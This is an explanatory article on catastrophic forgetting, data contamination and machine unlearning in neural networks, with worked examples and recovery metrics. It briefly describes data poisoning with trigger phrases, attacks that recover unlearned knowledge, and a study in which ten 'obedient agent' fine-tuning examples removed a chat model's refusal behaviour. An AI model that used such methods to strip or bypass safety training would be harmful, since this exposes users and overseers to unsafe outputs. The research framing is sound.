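# Irreversible and recoverable loss of knowledge and capability in neural networks

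## How later training damages a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, and training adjusts them until the function gives useful outputs. Developers often keep training a working network to add recent facts, a specialist subject or a style of answering. This later training can do harm in two ways. First, it can overwrite what the network learned before, and the resulting sharp fall in performance on earlier material is called catastrophic forgetting. Second, the new data can contain junk, false, poisoned, leaked or machine-generated material that changes what the network learns, which is called contamination. A little more training undoes some of this damage, but the rest persists.

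### Weights, loss and the stages of training

A network's adjustable values are its weights. Each unit takes in numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a simple non-linear operation. The small networks of the 1980s had a few thousand weights, while large language models have many billions. Everything a network has learned from its training data is stored only in its weights, and most weights contribute to a great many different answers.

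Training needs a measure of error, and that measure is the loss: a single number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the desired ones. For a language model the desired output is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in some text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. The gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The procedure moves each weight a small distance the other way and then repeats the step with further examples:

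new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the length of the step. The loss in this formula covers only the current examples. It leaves out material from last month's training, so it does not penalize a step that ruins an old answer while improving a new one.

Developers of language models run this procedure several times, on different data. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Continual pretraining resumes next-token prediction at a later date on more running text, such as medical papers or recent news. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a comparatively small, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning is a common kind of fine-tuning that uses requests paired with good responses, so that a model which could only continue text learns to answer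 questions. The arithmetic hardly changes between stages. Each stage starts from the weights that the last one left and changes them, and plain gradient descent doesn't mark which weights the model already relies on.

### An example with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the damage. It takes two numbers as input, multiplies each by the corresponding weight, and adds the results. Task A has one example, the input (1, 0), for which the correct answer is 1. With weights (1, 0), the model outputs exactly 1.

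Task B also has one example: for the input (0.6, 0.8) the right answer is 0. The model answers 0.6. Take half the squared error as the loss. The gradient is then the error times the input, 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.36, 0.48). With a learning rate of 1, a single step subtracts this from the weights and leaves them at (0.64, −0.48). The answer to B is now 0, as it should be, but the answer to A has dropped from 1 to 0.64. (A smaller learning rate would need many steps, but they would all run along the same line and end at the same point.)

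Retraining on A puts the first weight back to 1 and does not touch the second, because A's second input is zero. That repairs A and pushes B's answer up to 0.216. Both errors shrink if the training goes on alternating:

| Stage | Weights | Answer to A (target 1) | Answer to B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Train on B | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Train on A | (1, −0.48) | 1 | 0.216 |
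| Train on B | (0.870, −0.653) | 0.870 | 0 |
| Train on A | (1, −0.653) | 1 | 0.078 |
| Limit of alternation | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

The weights (1, −0.75) solve both tasks, so A and B do not conflict. Many other weights solve B equally well, and training on B alone stopped at the nearest of these instead of reaching (1, −0.75).

A training step on B changes the answer to A by the learning rate times the error on B times the overlap between the two inputs. The overlap is the sum of the products of matching entries, which here is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The answer to A therefore falls by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If B's input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the answer to A would not have changed. In their work on memory, O'Reilly and McClelland also write that, in neural networks in general, interference grows with the overlap between representations and with the learning rate.

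If task B has a second example, in which the right answer for the input (0, 1) is 0, the second weight must be 0, and B's first example then forces the first weight to 0 as well. Training on B until both errors vanish therefore ends at (0, 0) from any starting point. The model then answers 0 on A, and its weights hold no information about A, because a model that had never seen A would end at the same weights. Alternating between the tasks doesn't help either, since A needs a first weight of 1 and B needs a first weight of 0. Training on both tasks at once can only reach a compromise between these values.

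### The discovery of catastrophic forgetting

Researchers knew early on that new learning disturbs old learning in neural networks, but they underestimated how badly. The two papers usually credited with showing the severity of the problem came from psychologists, who were using these networks (then often called connectionist networks) as models of human memory.

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a network to add. According to *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989), it had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Three neighbouring units coded each digit, and the codes for 1 and 2 shared two units, so the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 were nearly the same even though the correct answers differed. When McCloskey and Cohen drew problems at random from the whole set, the network learned them all. They then tried a schedule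 closer to how schools teach. They trained the network on the "ones" (1 + 1, 1 + 2 and so on) until it made no mistakes, then on the "twos" without any further practice on the ones. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of this research, accuracy fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after five more, and zero by the fifteenth.

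Hetherington and Seidenberg reproduced the result with the same network, using 16 problems in each set and averaging five runs. The mean number of ones problems answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five passes. But they disputed what this meant, blaming much of the collapse on the rigid training schedule, since children do not finish learning the ones and then see only twos. This is a fair objection to the network as a model of a child, but it is less reassuring for engineers, because fine-tuning usually does train a network on one body of data and then another.

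McCloskey and Cohen tested whether a neural network forgets in the same way as people. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers' memory of the first pairs faded fairly gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, its memory of the first pairs collapsed.

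Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, came to the same conclusion from a different task. He trained networks on items one after another, then tested whether they could tell studied items from new ones. The networks rapidly lost items they had learned well, and more learning did not reliably improve their ability to make the distinction. Ratcliff tried several changes to the design, including starting with some memory already in place and adding information about context, but none solved the problem.

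French attributes this forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also makes such networks useful. Because similar inputs use the same weights, a network can handle examples it has never seen, but changing its response to one input also changes its response to similar ones. Several early remedies reduced the sharing, for example by letting only a few hidden units respond to each input. These remedies reduced forgetting but made the networks generalise less well to new examples.

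French also describes learning as movement through a space in which each point is one setting of all the weights. The experiments pointed to "weight cliffs" in this space, where even a small move wrecks earlier learning. The two-weight model has no cliffs because its answers change in proportion to its weights, so in this respect it makes forgetting look gentler than it is in a real network.

Later training still causes forgetting in modern language models. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) cite several recent reports of this in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, and they work out the mechanism in a small model of factual memory. As in the two-weight example, a gradient step on one new fact shifts the internal state for every old fact with a similar subject, in proportion to the similarity and to the error on the new fact. They also caution that a fact the model no longer recalls may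 still be present in its weights.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The obvious way to protect against forgetting is to keep including old examples in training, as alternation did above. Researchers call this replay. It requires keeping the old data, and the amount to store and rehearse grows with the number of tasks. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) proposed elastic weight consolidation, a method intended to work over long periods without replay. It became one of the best-known attempts to prevent forgetting.

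The idea is to attach each weight to its old value with a spring, and to make the spring stiff only where the old task depends on that weight. While the network trains on task B, it minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (w_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $w_i$ is a weight, $a_i$ is its value after training on task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The stiffness $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information, which near a solution measures how sharply the loss on A curves as $w_i$ changes. A weight that A does not depend on has an $F_i$ near zero and can change freely.

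In the two-weight model, this method solves both tasks without using A's data again. Task A depends only on the first weight, so the stiffnesses are 1 and 0. Training on the single original example of B then leaves the first weight at 1 and moves the second to −0.75. If $\lambda$ and both stiffnesses were 1, training would instead end with answers of 0.82 to A and 0.3 to B, both wrong.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same contrast in real networks. They first tested networks on a series of tasks made from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels of every image in its own fixed random order. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the first task as soon as it began training on the second. Pulling every weight towards its old value with equal strength reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With elastic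 weight consolidation, the network learned many tasks in sequence, and its error rate grew only modestly.

The second test was harder. An agent played ten Atari games in turn, each for long stretches. Each game could add at most 1 point to the agent's total, with the full point for play at human level or above. With plain gradient descent the total stayed below 1, because the agent never retained the ability to play more than one game. With the springs it learned to play several, but it also relied on a short-term memory for each game, which it replayed, and a small number of parameters reserved for each game.

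The method works only if some setting of the weights close to the old one serves both tasks, a limit that better engineering cannot remove. Such a setting is likely to exist in a very large network, because many different settings give the same performance. But none exists for the version of task B with two examples, so stiffer springs preserve task A only by making performance on task B worse. The springs must also be in place before the new training starts, because they cannot restore what a network has already forgotten.

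### Kinds of contamination

A network can forget task A even when every example in tasks A and B is correct. Contaminated data is the other source of harm, and it takes several forms. Junk text is low-quality writing, such as spam or shallow posts made to attract clicks, from which a model learns little and can pick up bad habits. False answers are wrong labels or untrue statements that the training treats as correct. Planted poison is material that somebody inserts on purpose, often to produce a particular behaviour when a chosen phrase appears. Leaked test items are exam questions that end up in the training data, so a high score may reflect memory of the questions more than the skill they are meant to measure. Machine-generated data are the outputs of other models, including their errors, and training successive generations of models on them can lead to a degradation known as model collapse.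 Contamination can also cause forgetting, and a single false answer may be enough. Suppose the true answer for the input (0, 1) in the two-weight model is −0.75. With that label, the two examples of task B lead the weights to (1, −0.75), and the model answers A correctly even though A is absent from the training. With the false label 0, the same training leads the weights to (0, 0), and the model gets A wrong.

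## What it means for a loss to be irreversible

After the two-weight model trained on both examples of task B, its weights were (0, 0) and held no information about task A. A single step on A's one example, at a learning rate of 1, would still restore the right answer, because that step teaches A from scratch. Likewise, with enough data and computing time, a developer can teach a large network almost anything it has lost, so an unqualified claim that a loss is irreversible is nearly always false.

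A claim that a loss is irreversible is testable if it comes with a repair budget, a list of permitted data and a comparison model. The loss is then irreversible if no repair within the budget, using only the permitted data, brings the damaged model to within a stated margin of the comparison model.

The same loss can look permanent or fully reversible, depending on what text is used to retrain the model and how much of it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used unlearning (a deliberate attempt to make a model lose chosen knowledge) to reduce a language model's accuracy on some of its training text from 78.9% to zero. They then retrained copies of the damaged model. Retraining on unrelated text a tenth the size of the lost material left accuracy at 0.02%. Ten times as much unrelated text raised it to 65.7%, and the lost material itself raised it to 79.2%.

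### Three kinds of loss

The mildest kind is loss of access, in which the model no longer outputs something that its weights still store. Repair can take very little work, and sometimes asking differently is enough. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes models that lost three percentage points on commonsense questions after fine-tuning to reason in Greek. The drop appeared in all 12 fine-tuned versions and came from how the test elicited answers, although it looked like ordinary forgetting. The models still had the ability and expressed it differently when they wrote at length.

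Erasure is a more complete loss, in which the weights no longer contain any information about the lost item, so having learned it before does not make relearning any faster. The two-weight model at (0, 0) had lost task A in this way.

A network can also lose some of its ability to learn, so that it performs worse than a fresh network after the same repair training. The fresh network is usually newly initialised, but a small repair dataset cannot train a language model from scratch. In that case, the sensible comparison is a copy of the model from before the harmful training.

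One network can suffer all of these at once, keeping some facts out of reach, losing others altogether and learning replacements poorly.

### What a 75% recovery shows

Suppose a model's accuracy on some subject is 80% before damage, 40% after damage and 70% after repair. The repair recovered 30 of the 40 lost percentage points, or 75% of the loss, but this doesn't necessarily mean that most of the knowledge was still there after the damage.

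Now give the same repair to a never-trained control, a model with a matched history that never saw the subject. It reaches 65%. Only 5 points of the damaged model's score can therefore be credited to surviving knowledge, because the repair data would have taught a newcomer the rest. Other results for the comparison models would change the diagnosis completely, even though the recovery stays at 75%:

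| Never-trained control after repair | Fresh network after repair | What the damaged model's 70% suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | Much of the knowledge survived |
| 65% | 65% | A little survived |
| 70% | 70% | No head start, as erasure would predict |
| 70% | 78% | No head start, and a weaker ability to learn |

The last row needs two comparison models because a control with a matched history may have had the same harmful training. It would then have the same damage, so a comparison with it would not reveal that damage.

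The scores before repair also matter. If the control started at 35%, the damaged model was already 5 points ahead and the repair added 30 points to each, so the surviving knowledge was in use before the repair. If both models started at 40%, the damaged model's extra 5 points appeared only during the repair, as one would expect if the knowledge had been hidden.

### Information left in the weights

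Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact criterion for erasure. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. If the model has truly lost this fact, its weights should not be predictably different from those it would have had in a world where the answer was 1949. In symbols,

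$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

Here $Y$ is the right answer, treated as a random quantity that could have been either year. The weights after the original training are $\theta$, which depend on $Y$ and on chance, such as the order of the training examples. $U$ is the unlearning procedure, so $U(\theta)$ is the weights it produces. The same test works if $U$ is any later training, including training that causes forgetting by accident.

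The symbol $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, define it as

$$I(x; y) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y)\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $p(y)$ gives the probabilities of the possible answers before anyone looks at $x$, and $p(y \mid x)$ gives them afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two, and it is zero only when they agree. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over the possible values of $x$. Suppose the two years are equally likely at first. Weights that reveal which year is correct carry 1 bit of information about it. Weights that only raise the probability of one year to 75% carry 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits. Erasure requires the weights to carry 0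 bits, which means the probability must stay at 50%.

A wrong answer is poor evidence of erasure by this standard. After the two-weight model trained on the single-example version of task B, its weights were (0.64, −0.48) and its answer to A was 0.64 instead of 1. If the right answer to A had been 2, the weights would have been (1.28, −0.96). Anyone who knew the training procedure could divide the first weight by 0.64 to recover the correct answer, so the weights still contain all the information about it even though the model gets A wrong.

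The criterion only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess. A model that knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago without remembering the actual date. Developers also can't compute the mutual information directly for a large model, because that would take many training runs in worlds with different right answers, and they have only one model. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) instead estimate "residual knowledge" from a model's internal representations. Models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to attacks that try to recover unlearned material.

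Some purposes do not require removing all information about a fact from the weights. The weights may still contain the fact even if no procedure within a given budget can extract it. The loss is then irreversible for that budget, although the fact has not been erased. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require dangerous knowledge to be hard enough to reach, but they prefer removal because developers tend to overestimate that difficulty.

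### The recovery rate

Deeb and Roger's practical test randomly divides a set of independent facts into two groups, T and V. The tester applies unlearning to both groups, retrains the model on T alone, and then asks it about V. Retraining on T can reverse a general tendency to withhold the material without teaching the facts in V again. Since knowing the facts in T does not help anyone guess those in V, a high score on V means that the weights still held those answers.

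$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

Both models get the retraining so that practice with the question format, or any other side effect, counts on both sides.

The recovery rate differs from the 75% in the worked case, which was a share of the lost points. If the same repair leaves the original model at 80%, the damaged model's recovery rate is 70/80, or 87.5%. But the never-trained control's rate would be 65/80, or 81%. A model can therefore have a recovery rate well above zero even if none of its knowledge survived, especially on multiple-choice questions, where guessing earns points. Deeb and Roger measured this baseline with invented birthdays, and a model that had never seen them answered at most 31.2% correctly after retraining. If the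 original model scored 90% on such questions, the recovery rate of a model that had never seen the birthdays would be at most about 35%.

With a test the size of Deeb and Roger's, the 5-point advantage in the worked case could also be due to chance. They tested 157 questions in each of two runs and put the margin of error at up to 5.5 percentage points.

A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not help the network recover V, even though the facts in V were still there. The method also requires facts that can't be inferred from one another, which rules out most skills. Nobody can divide the ability to write code, for example, into two halves so that training on one doesn't improve the other.

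### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify a loss by how far performance falls and how much of it returns. Let $E(\theta, X)$ be a model's score, such as accuracy, on a set of test tasks $X$ when its weights are $\theta$. The original weights are $\theta_0$, those after unlearning are $\theta_u$, and those after relearning are $\theta_r$. Two differences do the work:

$$\Delta_u(X) = E(\theta_0, X) - E(\theta_u, X), \qquad \Delta_r(X) = E(\theta_0, X) - E(\theta_r, X)$$

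The first is the drop caused by unlearning, and the second is the drop that remains after relearning. Xu and colleagues measure them on tasks $F$, which test the material the model was supposed to lose, and tasks $R$, which test what it was supposed to keep. When the model has lost the material in $F$, this gives four regimes:

| | $\Delta_u(R)$ near zero | $\Delta_u(R)$ large |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_r(F)$ near zero | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Reversible, catastrophic |
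| $\Delta_r(F)$ large | Irreversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

"Catastrophic" here means the model's other abilities collapsed along with the target. People who want to remove dangerous or private material aim for the bottom left cell.

In the worked case, $\Delta_u(F)$ is 40 and $\Delta_r(F)$ is 10. The definition has no threshold for "near zero", so it is unclear whether 10 qualifies. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that precise thresholds are hard to set because they depend on the task and the unlearning method. They do restrict the relearning data, which must be no larger than the unlearned set and can come from that set, related material or unrelated text, but not from the original pretraining corpus.

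These rules specify a budget and permitted data, but they compare the relearned model only with the original model before any repair. The loss of a fact therefore counts as reversible even if unlearning erased the fact and relearning taught it afresh. In several runs, the relearned model scored higher than the original on the lost material, for instance 83.8% against 78.9%, which makes $\Delta_r(F)$ negative. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve the model's representations, but part of the gain may come from extra practice on the tested material. Giving the original model the same practice, as is done for the recovery rate, would help to separate the two explanations. The four regimes usefully describe performance, but on their own they cannot distinguish loss of access from erasure.

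### Savings and the never-trained control

Psychologists have long studied memories that people can't recall by measuring savings, which is how much faster people relearn something than they first learned it. Researchers apply the same idea to neural networks. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes relearn time, the number of passes through the lost data that a model needs to regain its old accuracy. A short relearn time suggests that information remains, but Deeb and Roger object that the measure has no reliable baseline, since ten passes could be fast for one fact and slow for another. The Anamnesis Index, also in the survey, provides a baseline by dividing the model's relearn time by that of a model trained without the data. A value near 1 indicates successful unlearning, while a value far below 1 indicates that some of the information remains.

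Such a control is most clearly needed when two models behave alike, because equal behaviour before repair doesn't prove that knowledge has been erased. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they taught Korean to both, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A newly initialised network that had learned to copy the same outputs did not have this advantage, so the advantage came from the bilingual model's old weights.

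Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, defines savings for single facts, with the formulas

$$g_i^h(u) = L_i^h(u) - L_i^h(0), \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar{g}_i^{\,h} - \bar{g}_i^{\,h'}\right)$$

$L_i^h(u)$ is the log-odds of the right answer to fact $i$ after $u$ relearning steps, for a model with training history $h$. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, about 1 at 73% and about 2 at 88%. The gain $g$ is the rise in log-odds since relearning began, and $\bar{g}$ is its average after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. $S$ is $\bar{g}$ for history $h$, which includes the fact, minus $\bar{g}$ for history $h'$, which does not, averaged over all $N$ facts. A positive $S$ means that, on average, the model relearns facts it once knew faster than it learns facts it never knew.

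$S$ measures each model's gain from that model's own baseline, so it leaves out any lead that was visible before relearning. In the version of the worked case where the control starts at 35%, both models gain 30 points, so $S$ is zero despite the 5-point lead at the end.

Zhou also matches the control history so that familiarity with the words can't be mistaken for memory of the fact. For example, one invented fact is that Myrorak's element is zoridium. The control history mentions Myrorak in one sentence and gives zoridium as someone else's element in another, but it never connects the two.

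A control, meaning a model that never learned the facts in question, is easy to obtain when the facts are invented, since no existing model knows them. For knowledge from pretraining, a true control requires another pretraining run. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, and its unfiltered baseline was trained on 550 billion tokens. One strong filter removed more than 8% of the documents, so the filtered model also missed whatever else those documents would have taught it.

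### Hard cases

If the developer kept a checkpoint from before the damage, loading it restores the 80% at once, even if later training erased the subject completely from the current weights. The loss is then reversible for the developer but may be irreversible for someone who has only the damaged model. A test of what the damaged weights still hold must exclude the old checkpoint and any training data generated from it. Going back to the checkpoint also discards everything useful that the later training added.

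Repairing a model with the whole original corpus amounts to training it again. The damaged model may return to 80%, but the never-trained control should too, because the corpus contains the lost subject. Recovery is then 100%, and the final scores don't show whether any knowledge survived, although the speed of relearning might. This kind of repair is more useful for testing the ability to learn. If a fresh network reaches 80% on this corpus and the damaged one stalls at 74%, missing data cannot explain the gap.

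The repair might also teach the model the benchmark's answers. A model that memorises the answers to 60 out of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest will score about 70% on average, just like the repaired model in the worked case, without knowing anything else about the subject. Testing on facts that the repair left out, as Deeb and Roger do, guards against this. Removing exact duplicates from the repair data isn't enough, because differently worded questions may depend on the same fact. A control that gets the same repair also helps, since it would benefit from the same leak.

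Finally, a damaged model can match the control because both are broken. Zhou found one way to bring models with the two training histories almost level before relearning, by training both on wrong answers at a high learning rate. This reduced both to guessing and raised their perplexity on the training text to about 1,900. That means they were choosing among roughly 1,900 equally likely tokens at each step, so they could barely predict text. Zhou excluded the result because savings measured at that point would be meaningless. Before interpreting a match as erasure, a tester should check that the control can still handle ordinary text and learn an unrelated fact.

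Working models never match perfectly either. Zhou compared models with the same training history that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On a scale where 0 means identical answer probabilities, they were at least 0.040 apart on average. Zhou had planned to call two histories equivalent within a limit of 0.03, which even these models would have exceeded.

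## Forgetting: facts that are hidden and facts that are overwritten

When a fine-tuned model gets an old fact wrong, the fact may be hidden or overwritten, and an ordinary accuracy test can't show which. To find out, researchers have examined networks' internal activations, changed the prompts, retrained on related material and edited the fine-tuned weights.

### Signs of surviving knowledge

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied where forgetting occurs inside image classifiers. They trained networks on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and then on the other five, after which accuracy on the first five fell. They compared each layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) before and after the second task. Activations had hardly changed in layers near the input but had changed a great deal in layers near the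 output. Restoring the old weights in the layers nearest the output recovered much of the lost accuracy, more than doing the same in the layers nearest the input.

That reset shows that the lower layers still produced features the old upper layers could use. It doesn't show that the damaged upper layers still held anything, because it replaced their weights with ones from an old checkpoint.

A linear readout tests for old knowledge without using the old weights. The researcher freezes the damaged network and trains a single new layer to predict the old classes from the activations of one existing layer. Ramasesh and colleagues also ran this test, and it supported their conclusion that the higher layers cause most of the forgetting. Palit and colleagues report that, in later work, linear readouts often solved old tasks that a network's own outputs no longer solved. But a readout trains on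 old examples, so some of its accuracy may come from new learning. General features such as edges and textures might be enough to separate cats from trucks, even in a network that never trained on either. Training the same readout on a control network that never trained on the old classes would show how much of the accuracy comes from the old training.

Changing the prompt can sometimes recover lost behaviour without any training. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that fine-tuning makes a model too likely to treat any prompt as an example of the fine-tuning task, and they recovered lost behaviour by making prompts look less like the fine-tuning data. Sun and colleagues (2025) recovered behaviour by adding part of a line of reasoning to the prompt, or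 even a meaningless suffix. Part of a line of reasoning might give away some of the answer, but a meaningless suffix can't, so where the suffix worked, the model must already have had what it needed. A prompt that fails to recover a fact is much weaker evidence that the fact is gone, because another prompt might succeed.

### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that isn't caused by a loss of knowledge. They divide performance into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the model's ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. New training can ruin the alignment while leaving the knowledge nearly intact.

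Zheng and colleagues give an example from safety training. Llama 2 7B Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, had a safety score of 100% on a standard test, meaning it refused every harmful request. Fine-tuning it on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent cut the score to 0%. They then fine-tuned it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the score returned to about 99%.

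The speed of this repair suggests that the refusal behaviour was hidden rather than overwritten, but the test has two weaknesses. The refusals used for the repair came from the model as it was before the attack, so the data contained some of its old behaviour. Refusal is also a simple, uniform response, and ten examples might teach it to a model that had never had safety training. Zheng and colleagues did not try the same repair on such a model.

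Their experiment with invented biographies is stronger. They pretrained a new language model on statements about 100,000 people, giving details such as birthdays and universities, and fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out what remained, they took copies of the model at many points in training, trained each copy on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. Copies taken early in the new training scored nearly 100%, and those taken at the end still scored 96%.

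As in Deeb and Roger's test, the facts in the two halves were independent, so almost all the old knowledge must have survived. But the repair used half of a very large set of questions, so the result doesn't show that a few examples would have been enough.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the directions in which the weights moved. The first 150 steps on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question-answering training, apparently undoing it. Later steps moved the weights in quite different directions, especially in the layers nearest the input. Keeping the lowest layers fixed during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

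This places the source of forgetting in the lower layers, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues found it in the highest. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a small change in a low layer can grow as it passes upward, so activations would change most in the highest layers even if the cause lay below them. But that cannot explain why resetting the lowest layers of the image networks helped so little. The location of the damage probably depends on the kind of network and task.

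### Recall that collapses and returns

Zheng and colleagues had to retrain on old questions to bring the answers back. Palit and colleagues found a case in which old facts return while the model trains only on new ones. They also used invented biographies, with six facts about each person, such as birthplace and employer. For each kind of fact, they split the possible answers at random into two halves, and used them to build four sets of people:

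| Set | People | Stage | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | Pretraining | First half |
| B | 2,000 | Pretraining | Second half |
| B′ | 500 | Fine-tuning | Second half |
| C | 500 | Fine-tuning, in a separate run | Both halves |

Palit and colleagues pretrained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, until it recalled every fact in A and B. Fine-tuning on C then lowered recall of both sets slowly and steadily. Fine-tuning on B′ barely affected recall of B at first, but recall of A fell to 12% after about 50 steps. Recall of A then partly recovered as the model learned the new people, before declining slowly. They call these phases collapse, recovery and erosion.

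This first network had only attention layers, which move information between tokens. A second version also had feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Its recall of A fell to 53%, returned to 93% and then gradually declined to 75%.

The new biographies contained no information about the people in A, so the recovered answers must have stayed in the weights throughout. The answer rankings support this. When its recall was at its lowest, the first network still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts in A. It could still tell most of A's people apart, but it was choosing answers from the wrong half.

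The recovery also tracked how many of the new facts the model had learned rather than how many steps it had trained for. Depending on the learning rate and batch size, the lowest point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but in every case the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. This range is not universal, since with only 125 new people the lowest point came when the model had learned 89% of their facts.

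### Why the old facts disappear together

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory, a small network that links each subject to an answer. Fact $i$ has a key, which represents its subject, and a value, which is its answer. The key is a list of $d = 128$ numbers:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is a unit vector that all the facts share, and $e_i$ is a random unit vector specific to fact $i$. The number $\alpha$, usually 0.5, sets how much the keys have in common. In a language model, the shared part could come from the similar wording of questions about birthplaces.

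The value $y_i$ is one of 32 possible answers, again in two halves. The network predicts it in two steps:

$$h_i = W_1 k_i, \qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_2\,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert}\right)$$

The first weight matrix, $W_1$, turns the key into a hidden state $h_i$. Normalization then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, so only its direction matters. The second matrix, $W_2$, gives each possible answer a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$.

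During fine-tuning, the hidden state of an old fact $a$ changes at the rate

$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b \cdot k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

The sum runs over the $n$ new facts. The error $\delta_b$ is the gradient of the loss on new fact $b$ with respect to its hidden state, and $k_b \cdot k_a$ is the overlap between the two keys, like the overlap between inputs in the two-weight model. Random vectors with 128 entries overlap by only about 0.09 on average, so the overlap between keys comes almost entirely from their shared part and is close to $\alpha$. Every old state therefore moves in nearly the same direction, set by the average error $\bar\delta$.

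This average is large only if the new facts' errors have something in common. At the start of fine-tuning, the network spreads its predictions for new subjects over both halves of the answers. The correct answers in B′ are all in the second half, so correcting any of these errors raises the scores of answers in that half. The scores rise for old subjects too, and these answers then outscore the correct ones for the facts in A. The facts in B avoid most of this damage because their answers are in the second half.

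The collapse comes early because the network learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each one. In this network, the common part of their errors affects every hidden state with weight $\alpha = 0.5$. The part specific to one fact affects that fact's own state with weight $1/n = 1/128$, which is 64 times smaller. At the lowest point, the network recalled 17% of A, but for 93% of A's facts it still ranked the right answer first within the correct half.

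Removing either source of the common push replaced the sudden collapse with gradual forgetting. This happened when the keys overlapped less and also when the new answers came from both halves, as in set C.

### How normalization reverses the shift

Normalization fixes the total length of each hidden state, so a longer common shift shrinks the part that identifies the individual fact. If the two parts are perpendicular and equally long before normalization, the individual part ends up with 71% of the length it would have without the shift. If the shift is three times as long as the individual part, that figure falls to 32%.

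At first, weakening the individual parts reduces the training loss. The network makes confident wrong guesses about the new subjects, and a larger common shift drowns them out. Once it has learned the new facts, the individual parts point to the right answers, so the shift gets in the way and training shrinks it again. Palit and colleagues derive an approximate equation for the length of the shift, $s$:

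$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\left(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}}\right)}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

The length of the individual part is $\sigma$. The shared margin $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how far the shared direction favours the right new answers over the network's current predictions, and the individual margin $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. Everything outside the brackets is positive, so whether the shift grows or shrinks depends on the sign of what is inside them.

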